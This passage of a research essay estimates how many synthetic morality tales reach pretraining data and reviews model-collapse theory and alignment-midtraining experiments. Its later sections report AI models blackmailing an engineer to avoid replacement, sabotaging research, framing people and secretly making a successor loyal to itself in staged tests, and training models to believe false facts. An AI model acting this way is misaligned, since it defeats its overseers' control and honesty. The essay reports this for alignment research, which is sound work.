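Short pages may explain much of the gap between the 10% and 33% figures for English pages, since both audits used Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of the archive's captures passed their checks. If the same share of the Pew sample would have failed those checks, and the detector flagged none of those pages, the 33% would fall to 19%. Open Pangram also missed 28% of fully AI-written English text in one large test, which would bring the flagged share down to about 14%. This reconstruction is rough, but it suggests that 10% is too low for pages with enough text to hold a story.

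AI text is also unevenly spread. In the Pew samples from 2026, it appeared on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues found higher shares in a similar order, with 29.5% on .com and about 6% on .edu and .gov. They also ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group, which holds small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the highest, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard. Sites that exist to show adverts beside invented stories are probably near the bottom, so a developer who favoured well-connected sites would collect fewer morality tales.

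### What filtering removes and favours

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. Suppose a website publishes a long version of the diner story and Common Crawl copies the page. *AICC* (2025), which describes a web corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens, applies a common sequence of filters:

1. Exact deduplication removes identical copies. A copy in which Maria has become Elena gets through.
2. A language filter keeps pages in the chosen language.
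3. Simple quality rules remove pages that don't look like prose, for example because they repeat lines or consist mostly of bullet points. A fluent story in full sentences passes easily.
4. A safety filter removes pages with blocked web addresses or keywords. The diner story has nothing to block, but a frank story about a violent father might. This step could tilt the surviving fiction towards the wholesome, although no one seems to have measured it.
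5. Fuzzy deduplication estimates how many short word sequences two pages share, and removes one of them if the overlap is large. This should catch the copy with Elena, but not a newly written story in which a nurse gives her last twelve dollars to a disguised hospital owner.

Deduplication therefore works much better on the sentimental stories people used to forward than on those language models generate. When people forwarded a story word for word, deduplication could reduce thousands of copies to one. But a language model can write the same plot in different words each time, so every version may survive.

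He and Govindan's work gives some idea of how well machine-written prose survives the simple rules. They started with 50 million pages from recent snapshots, of which 32% had at least 200 tokens of English text. Applying Dolma's quality rules cut this to 27%, and removing pages that mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the same site cut it to 21%. Their finding that a fifth of sites are mostly machine-written is based on the remaining pages.

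None of the five steps checks for AI text. A developer could add a detector, but the cheap ones make many mistakes. Open Pangram catches about 72% of AI-written English text in the test mentioned above, and wrongly flags 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. If a third of pages contain AI text and the developer removes every page it flags, about one in eight of the remaining pages will still contain AI text. He and Govindan estimate that a commercial detector that recognises the newest models' text would cost over 300 times as much as their open one.

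Many developers also rank pages with a quality classifier, a small model trained to recognise good training text. Two widely used classifiers keep very different amounts of fiction. The FineWeb-Edu classifier imitates a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. The DCLM classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. Creative writing made up 1.9% of the corpus before either filter, 1.3% after FineWeb-Edu and 5.4% after DCLM.

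The DCLM figure covers all creative writing, so it doesn't show that the filter favours morality tales over other stories. But a filter that selects text resembling GPT-4's could well rank a tidy synthetic tale above a rambling human one. Developers often combine the two filters. *SmolLM2* (2025) recommends a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. Creative writing would make up about 2.9% of that mix if the shares Wettig and colleagues found also applied to it.

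Other classifiers learn directly from synthetic text. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained one on 200,000 examples of good documents, 190,000 of them from Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection that includes stories. Style matters even when a classifier is supposed to judge content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in an encyclopedia's style can raise its educational score enough to get it into the training data. It is an open question whether adding a neat moral to a story has a similar effect, but someone could easily test this by scoring the same few hundred stories with and without their closing lessons.

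### Stories that developers add on purpose

Ben Allal, Lozhkov and van Strien released Cosmopedia in 2024 as an open collection of synthetic text for pretraining. A Mistral model generated its textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles. Anyone who trained a model on the whole collection included these synthetic stories directly, without needing to crawl them from the web or pass them through a filter.

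More recent collections focus less on stories. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus whose documents each consist of a question, some reasoning and an answer. A sample of 100 SYNTH documents averaged 2.23 on the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.21 for 100 ordinary web documents. So synthetic text can score higher than ordinary web text on a standard quality test, at least when it is designed to teach.

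Large commercial models follow the same pattern. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, with synthetic data covering reasoning, factual knowledge and the use of software tools. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the fully synthetic part of the corpus consists of tasks and their solutions. Neither description mentions moral stories, but both are brief, and some developers publish nothing about their data.

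One decision to add stories to the training data could still matter more than all the stories a crawler finds. Anyone training a model could, for example, add the whole collection of three million synthetic fables.

### A rough estimate

No published figure gives the share of training data made up of synthetic morality tales, but three assumptions yield a rough one:

- AI wrote or heavily edited 10% of pages, as in the Pew audit.
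- 2% of those pages are stories, close to the share of creative writing that Wettig and colleagues found on the web as a whole.
- A quarter of those stories are morality tales. This is a guess, with no data behind it.

Multiplying these gives 0.05%, or one page in 2,000. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to analyse, so it would contain around 800,000 synthetic morality tales. Other plausible assumptions change the answer a lot:

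| Assumptions | AI-written | Stories | Morality tales | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10% | 2% | 25% | 0.05% |
| Higher AI share, from English-only pages | 33% | 2% | 25% | 0.17% |
| The same, after the DCLM filter | 33% | 5.4% | 25% | 0.45% |
| Few tales, after the FineWeb-Edu filter | 10% | 1.3% | 5% | 0.007% |

The highest result is almost seventy times the lowest. All the results are below the roughly 1% dose that Tice and colleagues used in their pretraining experiment.

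The calculation assumes that AI-written pages are as likely as other pages to be stories. If most AI-written pages are sales copy, the true figure is lower. But the estimate could be too low if tales presented as true were classified as news or personal blogs instead of creative writing. Wettig and colleagues also measured shares of text, not of pages. Morality tales are short, so they probably make up a smaller share of the words a model is trained on than of the pages.

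People write morality tales too. If a quarter of human stories also fit the pattern, the starting estimate implies nine human tales for every synthetic one. If AI text were on a third of pages, there would be only two human tales for every synthetic one. Synthetic tales could therefore be a tiny part of a corpus but a large part of its morality tales.

### Counting the tales directly

No audit appears to have counted moral narratives in a pretraining corpus. The closest study is *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026). It used two small classifiers, trained for the task, to score about 13 million passages from Dolma on features of storytelling, such as conflict, emotion and how far the text takes a character's point of view.

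Most passages scored near the minimum on features concerning characters, even though the researchers had oversampled narrative text. So most web text, including much that recounts events, gives little sense of anyone's thoughts or feelings. Reddit posts and old books from Project Gutenberg scored high on point of view and conflict, while Wikipedia scored low on both. Creative writing varied slightly more than the sample as a whole, so a developer who adds more of it can't be sure what kind of stories the model will train on.

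None of the features records whether a character does right, receives a reward or draws a lesson. The passages are also only three sentences long, too short to show a test in one paragraph and its reward in another. Because of the oversampling, Johnson and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the share of narrative in Dolma. They also used a version of Dolma from 2024. Visokay and colleagues put the share of .com pages with AI text at 7% early that year, about a quarter of the share in August 2026.

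Researchers could count synthetic morality tales directly with existing tools. At the rate in the starting estimate, a simple random sample of 10,000 pages would contain only about five. If researchers first used the classifier from Wettig and colleagues to select 10,000 pages of creative writing, they could expect about 250. Readers could then pick out the morality tales, and a detector could roughly separate the synthetic ones from those written by humans. Repeating the count after each filter would show whether the filters keep these tales more often than other pages.

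## How repeated stories could change what a model learns

Pretraining pushes a model's predictions towards the mixture of text in its corpus. If part of that text is synthetic, a model that learned this mixture perfectly would produce text like it in proportion to its share of the corpus.

### The mixture

Let p be the probability that human text continues in a certain way, s the same probability for synthetic text, and α the synthetic share. The probability in the combined text is

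q = (1 − α)p + αs

During training, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty over a large corpus is lowest when the model's probabilities equal q. A model that predicted p instead would have a higher average penalty, even if p described people better.

People and models both often cite nine values, including autonomy, care, respect and honesty, when they explain a moral judgement. By the counts in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), these nine make up 33.1% of the values people mention and 78.4% of those models mention. If a tenth of the moral text in a corpus came from models, they would make up 0.9 × 33.1 + 0.1 × 78.4 = 37.6% of mentions. With α at 0.35, they would make up 49.0%, and all other values together would shrink from 66.9% to 51.0%. A value that makes up 1% of people's mentions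 and that models never cite would fall to 0.65%, so mixing in model text would make such values rarer without removing them.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the percentages come from short explanations of everyday judgements and the figures for stories could differ considerably. Here α is the synthetic share of moral text, not of the whole corpus. If models learned about goodness only from morality tales, the starting estimate of nine human tales for every synthetic one would give an α of 0.10. But models also train on advice columns, novels, biographies and arguments between neighbours, which makes α smaller. If synthetic tales were only 0.05% of all the text that bears on morality, the nine values would rise from 33.1% to 33.12%.

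### Model collapse

The formula covers one round of training, but the next model may write tales too, and a later model may train on those. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

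The simplest example uses a bell curve, or Gaussian, instead of text. Suppose someone scores stories for how much the hero gives up, and the scores follow a bell curve. They draw 100 scores and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those scores most probable. They then draw 100 scores from the new curve, fit another, and so on. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is, so it underestimates the variance on average. With M samples, the expected variance of the fitted curve is 1 − 1/M times that of the curve the samples came from. After 100 generations of 100 samples, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%.

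That figure is an average, pulled up by a few runs in which the variance happens to grow. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the underestimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. This happens because random rises and falls don't cancel out when they multiply. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original amount.

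Themes can also disappear from stories entirely. If no story in a generation's sample has a certain theme, a model that learns only from that sample can't bring it back. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes for single words. A word that occurs λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of still being present after k generations. If the same holds for themes, and ten tales in the first collection are about keeping a promise that has become a nuisance, the theme has at least a 63% chance of lasting ten generations. With one tale, the minimum chance is about 10%, and with a thousand, survival is practically certain. In a corpus of billions of pages, all but the rarest themes would disappear very slowly this way.

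Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity began at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text. When they kept a random 10% of it in each generation, the damage was minor. Some of the narrowing probably came from beam search, the method they used to generate text, which looks for highly probable continuations. People also select text when they post only the tales that get a response, though they select for popularity.

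### Keeping the human text

Existing web text remains available after a model is trained, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two approaches, replacing the training data in each generation and adding to it. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and trained a new small model from scratch in each generation. Errors on unseen stories rose when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the stories were added to it.

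One story from the tenth generation of the replacement runs contains the words "sharing is always easy to share her meal with her mom". The sentence is garbled, but the lesson about sharing is still recognisable. This single sample is weak evidence that models can still reproduce a common moral after their grammar has degraded.

Fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data is a simpler case that shows why keeping old data helps. If each generation's data replaces the last, every round adds the same expected error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times that of the first model. If all the data stays, the data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the pool at that point. The effect of its noise is therefore multiplied by 1/i, and its contribution to the squared error by 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below 1.65 times that of the first model.

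In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found the same for the bell curve. With 100 samples per generation and nothing thrown away, the expected variance settles at about 98% of the original. They also tried a more realistic procedure in which the pool grows but each model trains on a fixed number of samples from it. Errors then grew slowly and often levelled off. Adding a little synthetic data helped when real data was scarce, but only increased the error when real data was plentiful, as human writing about right and wrong is.

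These results are less reassuring about rare kinds of goodness than about average error. The TinyStories experiment started with synthetic data, so it shows that later models can stay close to a set of GPT stories, however narrow those stories were. Low average error can also hide losses. In a similar test by Gerstgrasser and colleagues using pictures of faces, the model trained on all the accumulated data still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. An awkward apology like Paul's could disappear in the same way while the model's overall scores remained good.

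Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, but they expect models to lose some rare content and leave open how much and how fast. These three replies come from overlapping teams, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

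More recent papers study how much human text each round of training needs. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* compares a constant share of real data with a shrinking one, and proves that the shrinking share fails in the long run. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses a training pool that keeps all earlier data and receives the same amount of new human data each round. If every model copies the pool perfectly, the pool drifts back towards the human distribution, even from a skewed start, but this can take a very long time. If the starting pool is as large as one round's additions and a tenth of each addition is human, about two-thirds of the original skew remains after 100 rounds.

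Real assistants don't copy the pool perfectly. Post-training seems to push their stories in the same direction each time, towards less conflict and tidier endings. The effect of such a push can be estimated with the nine values. Today's models have moved about two-thirds of the way from the human figure of 33.1% towards 100%. Suppose every new model moves two-thirds of the way from its own training text towards 100%, and each round mixes the latest model's text with human text:

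| Synthetic share of moral text | Nine values after one round | Nine values in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| 35% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| 90% | 74% | 91% |

A single generation of synthetic text with a consistent slant is enough to shift the mixture, so the worry about morality tales doesn't depend on model collapse. As long as humans write most moral text, nearly all of the shift happens in that first generation. Later generations matter much only when human text has become scarce.

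### How much synthetic text, and how varied

Some researchers think even a little synthetic text is harmful. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the results of models that predict a number.

Larger tests on language models have had more mixed results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They mixed ordinary web pages with two main types of synthetic text: web text rephrased by a model, and textbook chapters written by a model on topics taken from the web. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in smaller training runs, but it rose with scale. When textbooks made up a third of the corpus,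 a model with 1 billion parameters did better than one trained on web text alone once the training data passed about 20 billion tokens, but when they made up two-thirds, it did worse.

A tale that a chatbot writes from a one-line request is more like the textbooks than like the rephrased pages, because no human author supplied the details, so the safe share may be lower for tales. But Kang and colleagues judged their models by average error in predicting text from a wide range of sources. A model could do well on that measure and still predict that every hungry stranger in a story will turn out to own the building. They also trained each model on only one round of synthetic text, so they didn't test what happens over successive generations of models.

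The variety of synthetic text matters as well as its amount. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) gives human text an average diversity score of 89.15 and synthetic text 79.60. The size of the model that generated the text made no significant difference to the score. Vocabulary also grew much faster in human text as more text was added. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that standard synthetic data helps at first but brings diminishing returns because its style lacks variety. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that varied output mattered more than consistent formatting, and that the rephrasing prompt affected results more than any other choice.

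Using several models might also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that this could reduce knowledge collapse, a continuous narrowing of the ideas in circulation. The benefit may be smaller for stories, since Thennal and Hatzel found that different companies' models write stories that resemble one another more than human stories do.

Variety in wording and variety in content affect a model differently. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested models trained on a corpus with less varied words and sentences but the same topics and knowledge. These models adapted to new tasks just as well after further training, but did worse on tasks they attempted without it. Morality tales instead vary in wording but teach few lessons. To measure the effect of having few lessons, researchers could train one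 model on 10,000 tales with 100 lessons and another on 10,000 tales with 5,000 lessons, keeping the variety of wording equal.

### Why a model might keep fables separate

The mixture formula treats all moral text alike, but a language model predicts each word from the words before it, so its predictions depend on the synthetic share among texts that begin in a similar way. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* points out that this share is the same in every context if real and synthetic text cover the same contexts equally. Morality tales clearly don't meet this condition, because they are common in some contexts and practically absent from others.

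Suppose a corpus of 100 million pages includes 50,000 synthetic tales, or 0.05% of the total. Suppose also that one in 100 of these tales and one in 100,000 of the other pages contain a scene where an old man in a torn coat counts his coins. The corpus then has about 500 synthetic pages with this scene and 1,000 others. The synthetic share of pages, α, is one third among pages with this scene, close to zero among court transcripts, and one in 2,000 overall.

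A model trained on this corpus could therefore predict that the old man is rich in a tale but not in a transcript. Readers make such distinctions easily. Someone who has read a hundred fairy tales doesn't expect a real frog to be a prince. If models separate genres as well as readers do, millions of tales would mainly make them better at writing such tales.

Models probably learn to tell kinds of text apart. Some of the evidence comes from research on labelling training documents by source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes an early example, CTRL, a model trained with a code for the source in front of each document. Users could then steer its writing by choosing a code. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model whose training documents each began with their web address needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100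 billion. Labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference to training speed, perhaps because these can be inferred from the text itself.

Labels may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages so the researchers knew the hidden type of every text. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the type from a short prompt, but about as good when the prompt was longer. Marking every synthetic tale as fiction during training might therefore mean that a model needs more text to recognise an unmarked one.

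### What would have to carry over

The tales can narrow a model's picture of goodness only if they change its predictions about kinds of text where such tales are rare. This could happen most easily if the model doesn't distinguish the tales from factual accounts. Many sentimental posts are presented as true. The story of the girl bidding for her mother's police dog reads like local news, and a model may treat it as news. Its predictions about real auctions, bidders and bereaved children could then change slightly, along with its predictions about stories.

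Developers can already make models treat false statements as facts by training them on synthetic documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares this method, which needs a separate training run for each fact, with a new one that trains a model once to accept whatever false fact its prompt contains. The new method came close to the older one on some tests and fell short on others. But documents written to teach a fact state it openly and repeatedly. A morality tale only implies that strangers reward kindness, and it is unclear how well a model learns a general rule from such examples.

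Researchers could test this by adapting *FictionalQA* by Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), a set of synthetic web-style documents about invented events, with questions about each event. They could write the same event as a news report, a supposedly true post and an obvious fable, train a separate model on each version, and ask all three models how such events usually turn out.

Tales could also influence answers to questions that give no hint of genre. When asked for an example of a good person, a base model weighs all the kinds of text in which such an example might appear. Suppose kindness brings a surprise reward in 90% of morality tales and 2% of other accounts, and the model gives the tales a weight of 20%. It will then describe a reward in 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 2 = 19.6% of its answers, nearly ten times the rate in the other accounts. Its examples of goodness are skewed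 in this way even though it predicts each kind of text correctly.

This second route seems more likely for assistants, because people often ask them short questions with little context. Post-training could also give the tales more influence by rewarding warm, tidy answers. Hamilton and Mimno's finding about lighthouse keepers suggests how strong this amplification can be.

The third possibility is that tales change internal representations that the model also uses elsewhere. The model uses the same parameters to make predictions about fables and about office disputes. If thousands of tales tie the representation of kindness closely to sacrifice and reward, a description of a kind colleague might activate those associations too. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) offers some indirect support. The study compared two versions of Google's BERT, an older model that fills in missing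 words, with one version trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia plus about seven thousand novels. It found that fiction significantly affects how the model produces characters. This finding is about how the model writes about people, and it isn't evidence that the model misjudges real ones.

Researchers could also test for this kind of leakage by comparing two base models whose corpora differ only in the tales. Both models would continue the openings of fables, diary entries and witness statements in which somebody needs help. If the models keep genres apart, the difference between their continuations should match the tales' share of texts with similar openings, so it should be large for fables and close to zero for witness statements. If the difference for diary entries or witness statements is well above that share, the tales have changed what the model predicts about people.

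## What happens when models are trained on stories of good conduct

Several teams have trained models on synthetic texts about good conduct and then tested how the models behave. Almost all the texts describe AI systems, because the researchers wanted to make assistants safer. These experiments are still the best evidence on the last two steps in the argument, that training on such texts changes a model and that the change survives post-training.

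### Documents about good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues started with 2,671 test questions in which an AI can act acceptably or take a harmful action that would serve its own ends. In one, an AI is designing its successor and could secretly make the new system loyal to itself instead of its developers. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents that show an AI behaving well in a similar situation and explain why it rejected the alternative. They also wrote about as many that show an AI behaving badly. The documents include news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, film plots and science fiction passages. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the documents.

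The table gives the share of questions on which a model chose the harmful action. "Throughout" means about 1% of the text in both pretraining and midtraining was synthetic, while "midtraining only" used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The last column gives results on the matched questions after identical post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Synthetic documents | Matched questions | Unmatched questions | After post-training |
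|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |

The documents about good AI worked about as well on the unmatched questions, so the models learned more than the answers to particular questions. But they didn't have to generalize far, since both sets of questions concern AI safety and offer two choices.

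The documents about bad AI had little effect when they were spread through the whole of training, and none on the unmatched questions. But a tenth of the amount had a much larger effect when it came late. A morality tale that a developer adds to midtraining may therefore affect a model more than one that a crawler happens to collect. Early text can have a more lasting effect, however, since after post-training the good documents had a larger effect when they had been present throughout than when they had only come late.

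Oddly, the model trained throughout on synthetic documents about AI behaving badly behaved better than the model trained without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. They trained only one model per condition, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Ordinary web text about AI can apparently shift a model's choices too. When the researchers removed most AI-related text from the corpus and added no synthetic documents, the base model chose the harmful action on 31% of the matched questions instead of 45%. However, the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, about twenty times the highest estimate above for the share of morality tales.

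Training on the good documents somewhat reduced general ability. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. With documents throughout, most of the loss was on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning.

### Stories and plain description

Most of the successful documents resemble short articles explaining directly what an AI did and why. Tice and colleagues also tried adding long fiction during midtraining. One set contained 5,219 works of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These works averaged nearly 170,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. Another set contained 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being who is often not the main character. Both sets worked much less well than the articles.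 The articles were closer to the test questions, which may explain much of the gap. Tice and colleagues also point out that many of the words in fiction describe plot, scenery and other characters.

A short morality tale wastes few words in this way, so it may have more in common with the articles than with the novels.

Anthropic had more success with stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct a failure in the company's earlier models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in staged tests to avoid being replaced. The team generated about 12,000 stories, averaging around 2,500 tokens, that narrate an AI character's reasoning and feelings as it sets healthy boundaries, limits its self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many are about ordinary conversations with a challenging user, and the stories weren't designed around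 the tests.

The team added the stories to other synthetic documents, many of them about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. The stories reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large collection of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Some of the improvement may have come from the extra text, since larger collections of documents made the same way also worked better. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. They believe that the portrayal of psychological health is important, but say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have been enough. They could test this by training another model on the same number of stories, with the same events but without the character's thoughts. If those stories worked equally well, it would be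 more plausible that simple, formulaic tales can also influence a model.

### Actions and reasons

Explaining why an action is right seems to help a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations closely modelled on their tests, which tempt an AI to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The assistant resists in every conversation, but the training only cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%.

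The team then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and act openly, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing but spent more time reasoning about its values. In one case, it faces an unfair performance test and could falsify the data. It refuses, explains why, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Training on responses like this cut the rate to about 3%. The instruction may have improved the responses in other ways, so the added reasoning may not explain the whole drop.

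An even more efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which a user facing a hard ethical choice asks for advice. One user, who manages security for a power grid, asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The team needed about 85 million tokens of conversations modelled on the tests to get the same result. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the team skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

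Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, compared giving reasons for rules with giving more detailed rules. They trained models first on synthetic documents discussing a specification (a text that sets out how a model should behave), then on example conversations. They used three versions of the specification, all with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added sub-rules of about the same length as those explanations.

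Adding either sub-rules or reasons to the rules reduced misbehaviour. Reasons were better at preventing one fault, in which a model misinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons.

Morality tales give only a few reasons for good conduct. Maria says that everyone deserves to eat, and later tells her children that kindness always finds its way home. If models learn more from reasons than from deeds, repeating the second reason across a thousand tales could influence them more than the free meals those tales describe.

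### Whether a value spreads beyond its subject

Li and colleagues showed that training a model on documents can affect what it learns from later examples. They first trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant has those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

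Tales could affect post-training in a similar way. Developers train assistants on many examples of kindness, and most of these fit more than one explanation. A base model that has seen thousands of tales in which kindness is rewarded might generalize differently from those examples than one that hasn't, though this hasn't been tested.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) generated about 2,500 invented memos, research abstracts and news items about animals. These are the texts that most resemble morality tales in one important respect, because they consistently show caring about animals leading to good results, without ever stating that people ought to care. In one, a city makes room for wildlife, and nearby farms get better crops. Brazilek and Tidmarsh varied the subjects but deliberately repeated phrases such as "optimal outcomes" to tie compassion to success.

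After training on the documents, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 77% on 26 questions that test concern for animals. It scored 40% when trained instead on question-and-answer pairs with a similar message. The documents had an advantage in this comparison because they gave the model about 27 times as much text to learn from.

The animal model also gave significantly more compassionate answers to questions about humans than a model trained on documents about dense cities. One question was from an office worker who was tired of a homeless person asking for money. But there were only a few of these questions, and the models' answers often turned into gibberish. On questions about animals, the animal model was worse than the city model at recommending practical steps. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that it may have avoided engaging with situations in which animals could be harmed.

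There is some evidence that repetitive texts in which virtue is rewarded can strengthen a general value in models. We don't know whether the models also came to expect virtue to be rewarded. They are public, so anyone could test this by asking them what happened to the profits of a farm that gave its hens more space.

Models generalised less beyond their training examples in a test with invented rules. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, created a fictional world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They trained models on documents about a charter with seven rules for sharing out the work, then on examples that demonstrated only five of them. Their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. A smaller model followed them 37% of the time with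 the documents and 26% without.

The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed the two rules in use with documents that only described them. Morality tales show a character acting on a rule, so they may influence a model more than a general statement that people should be kind.

### How well the effects last

Later training can weaken these effects or hide them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an attempt to extend the work of Tice and colleagues to a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. One version trained on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, and another trained on the same number about bad AI. Both then trained extensively in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

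On the original multiple-choice questions, the two versions still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In most conversation tests, they behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a version trained on neither set. All three had similar average scores when they worked as agents on longer tasks.

A possible explanation is that both kinds of document made the model more sensitive to the issues, and this mattered more than how the AI in them behaved. If morality tales work the same way, a model trained on them might mention kindness and sacrifice more often without learning that kindness is always rewarded.

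A few contrary examples can also outweigh much more earlier text. Baines and colleagues trained their largest model on 190 million tokens of midtraining text centred on the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure dropped to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew against the charter. In conversation, however, both versions endorsed the charter about equally, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the change.

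This result may do little to weaken the worry about morality tales. Commercial post-training uses far more than 164 examples, but few of them are likely to contradict the tales, because developers have little reason to train an assistant to say that generosity usually goes unnoticed. If most examples of kindness in post-training are compatible with the tales, this is closer to the case where the charter documents kept their influence.

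Whether the effect of the animal documents lasted depends on the comparison. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, their lead over the question-and-answer pairs had fallen from 36 percentage points to less than one. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that the animal model was still 11 points ahead of the city model at that point. Both kinds of training about animals therefore probably had some lasting effect.

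The behaviour that later training rewards also matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but this reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these texts are about AI, while morality tales are about people, and an assistant may be more likely to model its behaviour on an AI character than on a human one. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found a larger effect when their documents said that AI assistants care about animals than when the documents didn't mention AI. *Story Imprinting* found that traits can also pass from human characters to an assistant, but tales about people may have smaller effects than texts about AI.

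Some teams also put more effort into variety than someone posting sentimental stories for advertising money is likely to. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, divide these into several thousand subtypes and write several documents for each. They asked for a range of tones, including some critical of the constitution, and banned overused names such as Chen and Sarah. Claude then reviewed and rewrote the drafts.

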